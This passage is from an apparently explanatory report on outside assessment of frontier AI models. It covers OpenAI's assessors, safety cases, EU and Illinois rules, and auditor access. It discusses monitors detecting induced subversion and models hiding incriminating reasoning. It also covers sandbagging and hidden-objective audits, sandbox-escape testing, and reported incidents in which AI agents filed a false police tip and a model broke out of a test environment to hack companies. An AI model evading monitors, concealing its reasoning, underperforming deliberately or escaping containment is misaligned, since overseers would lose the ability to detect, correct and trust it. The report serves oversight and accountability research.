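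The claim about detectable reasoning covers reasoning that may never have occurred. Researchers can train or instruct models to attempt subversion, then count how often a monitor detects it from the chain of thought or the activations. They can also test whether a model can complete a hidden task without writing out any reasoning. At most, these tests establish how often a monitor detects subversion that researchers induced in a particular model. That rate may not hold for the next model, since GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the field was "unprepared" for models that recognise tests and reason opaquely.

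Detectability is the most important of the four claims because the evidence for the others partly depends on it. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record in internal use and testing is much weaker evidence.

### The other assessors and their access

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to a separate assessment of the monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way). Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a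 lot like contract work.

Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

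Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote. The magazine argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, had already written that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that they designed their studies inconsistently.

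But Anthropic has given outsiders much more without waiting for standards. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's researchers received company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. So far only METR has this status. Assessors on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

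Restricted access mainly weakens findings of no problems, because it makes existing problems less likely to be detected. For example, an employee may know about an incident that no monitor recorded, and a company that picks the interviewees can leave that employee out, even unintentionally.

Apollo's terms reduce this problem. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. However, Apollo can't report omissions it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

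Assessors also need time to use their access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong or overconfident.

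### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in other industries where failures can kill people.

A developer might argue that a coding agent is safe enough for its own staff to use because the agent rarely attempts anything harmful, monitoring would stop most of its attempts, and the sandbox would contain the rest. Behavioural tests support the claim about attempts. To support the claim about monitoring, the developer could plant bad actions in the agent's records and count how many the monitor catches. To test the sandbox, it could have its most capable models try to escape. A reviewer can then see which evidence each claim depends on and look for the weakest claim.

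A safety case doesn't always have to show that a model has no hidden goal. If a sandbox would contain even a hostile model, the model's goals matter much less when it is used there. OpenAI follows this reasoning during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment and relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox.

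The parts of the argument can fail together, since a model capable enough to fool the monitor may also be able to escape the sandbox.

OpenAI has made only a limited commitment to safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but treats full safety cases only as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

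In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development. This is closer to a requirement, but how strict it is depends on what evidence would make a model fail.

Some of the September guidelines address weaknesses in the evidence. For instance, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. To keep a model's chain of thought useful as a held-out check, automated graders should not see it during training, because a model that loses reward for incriminating thoughts may learn to stop writing them down.

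Anthropic's risk reports have a similar purpose. In the report on Mythos Preview, the argument about hidden goals rested mostly on audits, monitoring and tests of secrecy. Evidence from activations, such as signs that a model suspects it is being tested, has had more of a supporting role.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method of these reports in October 2026 but affirmed that the risk is low. These judgements can both be correct. For example, a model may be low-risk because it isn't yet capable of doing much damage, even if the audits of its goals are unreliable. But a developer that reuses the reports' argument for a more capable model will need the method to be sound.

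### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't require them to bring in outside testers or give anyone access to a model's internals, so they could do the adversarial testing entirely with prompts.

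When the European Commission evaluates a model itself, Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code alone would reveal little about what a model has learned, but the wording could probably also cover weights and activations, which the article doesn't name.

OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under the Act. It relies on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, which the company's own Preparedness Framework does not, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A statement that a model complies with one framework therefore doesn't establish that it complies with the other.

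In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, but a duty to have an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor access to a model's internals. Without running the model, an auditor could use documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety procedures. This check would be valuable, particularly since none of OpenAI's four assessors will do it, but it wouldn't verify the model's behavior.

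All these duties are easier to meet than the strongest claims people might base on them are to prove. A developer can prove that it carried out adversarial testing by producing the records, but the records don't prove that the model has no dangerous failures. Similarly, a completed audit doesn't prove that the model has no hidden goal.

### Whether auditors need to see inside

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits require white-box access and information about how the developer built the system. One reason is that an auditor who can only send queries can't test the model separately from the filters around it. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the product passes, but the auditor doesn't learn whether the model would give one without the filter. That matters if a user gets around the filter or someone steals the model without it.

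They also conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had. "We found no subversion" is weaker evidence when it comes from a team that sent prompts for a week than from one that spent four months with the training records.

The experiments since 2024 support some kinds of access more than others. Further training exposed the sandbagging model that investigators had rated the safest of five, and searching the training data quickly led auditing agents to the documents behind the Haiku model's hidden objective. Reading activations gave more mixed results. An auditor who had to choose might do better to ask for the training data and permission to train the model than for activations. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which assesses models for developers and so has an interest in deeper access, but the results above come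 from other teams.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving auditors inside access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, a leak of training methods would help competitors, and records of real use contain customers' private information. Some developers have also questioned whether auditors need inside access at all. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying the European Union, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who cite this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

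The security problem has partial solutions. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its weights. They also suggest secure rooms and legal agreements like those that auditors in other industries use. OpenAI's arrangements already include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. These measures weaken the case for withholding activations. They do less to protect trade secrets that an assessor reads on Slack or hears from an employee, because the assessor will still remember them after leaving. But Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets, and it limits what METR may publish instead of whom METR may talk to.

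Access to a model's internals and records is less useful if nobody can interpret them. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the systems. They begin with the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department, and Google's Gemini breaking out of a test environment and hacking several companies.

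When Anthropic replayed its own incidents, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning gave the investigators an explanation to test. If the model had reasoned silently, they could still have changed the evidence and compared its actions, but they would have had less idea which changes to try. A court or regulator deciding whether a developer should have foreseen an attack would face the same difficulty with a model that reasoned silently, even with a legal right to inspect it.
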